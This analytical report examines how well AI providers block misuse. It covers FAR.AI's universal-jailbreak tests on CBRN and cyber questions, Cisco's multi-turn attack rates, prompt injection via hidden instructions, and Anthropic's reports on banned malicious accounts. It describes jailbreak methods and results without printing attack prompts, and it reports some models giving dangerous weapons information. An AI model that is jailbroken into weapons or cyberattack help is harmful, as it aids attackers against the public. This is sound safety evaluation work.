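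The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,500. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. The researchers used the combinations to ask for help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To advance, a combination had to succeed on at least four of eight questions in an area and then on at least half of 24 others. It counted as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 questions in the area.

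| Company | Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The tester had not tailored the 500 combinations to any model, yet 77% were universal in at least one area on Grok 4.5, and 46% were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal in any area on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

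FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 shows why old exploits need a retest on each new model. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened only its biology safeguards.

The results are good evidence that Google and SpaceXAI had not fully blocked known techniques. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts because they expected providers to have patched exact copies, so the two companies may have blocked the original wordings but left the underlying methods usable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards also stopped the rewritten versions. The test can't show whether Google and SpaceXAI had missed these techniques or had recorded them and decided not to act. Google's reply that jailbreaks differ in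 severity is partly fair, because the researchers checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were accurate.

A zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers left out methods that keep adjusting an attack in response to the model's replies, which they consider particularly effective against the best-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in AI Frontiers that someone had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks. FAR.AI also gave the companies its full results before publication, so a good score on the same techniques next year may only show that a company trained its safeguards against them.

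FAR.AI's estimate that a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol would cost more than $14,200 to find comes from the same kind of calculation as the publisher's 1%. The figure reflects how many combinations the researchers tried, so it is identical wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 on biology, and can't rank Fable 5 against Sol. For a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks, FAR.AI published a cost of $24, but the paper also estimates $206 for an attacker who wants one jailbreak and checks that it is reliable. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under both methods.

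The estimates include only the price of the requests, so they don't account for the effect of bans. If a provider reviews accounts, a real attacker who sent hundreds of questions about chemical weapons might lose the account before finding an exploit that worked.

### Longer conversations

FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude models had success rates in the low single digits with single prompts and between 11% and 16% in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations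 than with single prompts, and one of them had the lowest conversation rate of any model tested, about 8%.

These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because Cisco's tests also covered milder subjects such as profanity. But they show that a provider that replays only single prompts can overestimate or underestimate its exposure. Conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off and roughly half as often with it on, so a replay test should use the settings that customers use.

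Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends that organisations publish success rates for each family of attacks with every model release, and hold back a release if results get worse in the areas that matter most. It also suggests manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The gap was at least that large for more than half of the 15 models. Reporting by family would suit a provider with a register, since its entries are already grouped that way.

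### What companies report about the people they catch

Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six months. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* adds that the increase was concentrated among people who asked for help with the later stages of an attack, such as stealing passwords from a compromised system.

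Anthropic says this is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but other factors could also explain it. If the first period had 33 serious attackers and 67 minor ones, and better safeguards then discouraged all but 26 of the minor ones, the serious share would rise to 56% with no additional serious attackers. Better detection of complex attacks would have a similar effect. The selection of accounts may also have contributed, because Anthropic included only those with enough detail to analyse, and long, elaborate attacks leave more detail than crude ones.

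Anthropic's September report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involve distillation, cyberattacks, political influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and biology. The table shows what the people behind some of these cases had achieved by the time Anthropic acted. The Yemen case comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

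| Case | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| Political hacker in Europe | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminals who stole data for ransom | Theft of over a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records |
| Spy whom Anthropic links to Russia | Theft of over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority |
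| French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles published, with few real readers |
| Company that profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A pilot, with no sign that the later stages had reached real targets |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Test launch of a guided rocket, which apparently failed |

In some of these cases the bans came early enough to prevent most of the harm, and in others they came too late. Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they can't show how quickly it usually acts.

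The biology cases are harder to judge. Anthropic described five, all involving working scientists, and did not claim that any of them meant harm. One had asked for help applying for a grant to alter the chikungunya virus at a military institute. If that research was defensive, banning the scientist did not stop anyone from making a weapon.

Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, in the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one distillation case. This is encouraging but weak evidence that their safeguards work. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, and people skilled enough to get past its safeguards may also be good at avoiding detection.

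Another article in The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. A ban was evidence that the blocks had failed if ChatGPT had already given the user such answers.

### Why counts of bans do not measure misuse prevented

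The number of banned accounts does not show how many attackers continue. If a provider has 1,000 attackers with one account each and catches half of them, it bans 500 accounts and 500 attackers continue. A provider that has 500 such attackers and catches them all also bans 500 accounts, but no attackers continue. An attacker with thousands of accounts would increase the total further without making the provider's customers any safer.

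The companies also choose what to report about themselves. A long list of disrupted operations makes a company look vigilant, and it has little reason to publicise the ones it handled badly. Outsiders can sometimes check the parts of a case that took place outside the company's systems. For example, Anthropic's findings about the Gulf surveillance firm matched what journalists had published about the firm's products in 2023. But outsiders can't check what happened inside Claude or how many similar cases Anthropic left out.

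The largest gap in measurement is the people nobody caught. In two of the nine influence campaigns in the September report, Anthropic's investigation began with a tip from outside. Tips like these can help a provider estimate how much it misses. Suppose a provider finds 80 operations by itself, and researchers and other companies independently find 20 on the same service. If 12 of those 20 are also on the provider's list, the provider seems to catch about 60% of operations. The total would be about 80 / 0.6 = 133. The two lists together contain 88, so about 45 would remain undiscovered.

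With only 20 outside cases, the estimate is rough, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 200. The estimate also assumes that outsiders and the provider don't tend to find the same operations. They probably do, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to find, so the true number of missed operations is likely to be higher than the estimate. The estimate is still better than assuming that no operations were missed, as a plain count of bans encourages people to do.

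### Attackers who go elsewhere

A ban may also move an attacker to another company's model. Let d be the share of banned attackers who switch to another model, and r the share of the original model's help that the new one gives them. If harm is proportional to help, the ban prevents this share of the harm they would have done:

1 − d × r

If 80% of banned attackers switch to another model that is 90% as useful to them, the ban prevents 28% of the harm. If the new model is only 30% as useful, the ban prevents 76%. A provider can't observe how many attackers switch or how useful the new model is to them, because it can't see what people do after they leave.

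Some attackers use more than one service. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept coming back to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign that was using Claude to produce posts in batches of 50. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how an attacker refused by one model tries others until the attacker gives up, attracts the attention of security staff or finds a model weak enough to use. FAR.AI's results suggest that such a model is not hard to find.

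Evidence also suggests that attackers are worse off when they have to switch to another model. Criminals steal and resell access to Claude, and one group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to get an unreleased version. They would have less reason to do this if other models served them equally well. However, Anthropic notes that stolen access also gives attackers free computing power and makes their activity look like someone else's, so some would want it even if Claude were no better than other models.

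How much a ban achieves therefore depends on the task. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can buy the attack on the black market or use a model with fewer safeguards, so r is close to 1. For the most advanced work, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, few models may be good enough, and r is lower. As weaker models improve, r rises and the same ban prevents less harm.

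Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. To build their grading lists, Timm and colleagues needed sample answers to their harmful questions, and they got them from a jailbroken copy of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They didn't test whether the answers were accurate, so this is better evidence that the model will answer harmful questions than that it can answer them well.

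More capable open models won't necessarily be much harder to misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from the UK AI Security Institute showed that more capable models resist attacks only slightly better than weaker ones. Leading companies achieved large improvements by deliberately investing in defenses such as separate classifiers, which people running their own copy of a model can leave out.

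A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still record exploits and ban people, and may need to more than most companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models by hiding instructions in text they read. Within 15 attempts, the instructions took control of one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a banned user can still download the open-weight model.

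Banning an attacker does not always stop a system they have already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. According to The Next Web, the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. None of the seven measures can be calculated for such a system, because no provider has its logs and there is no account to close.
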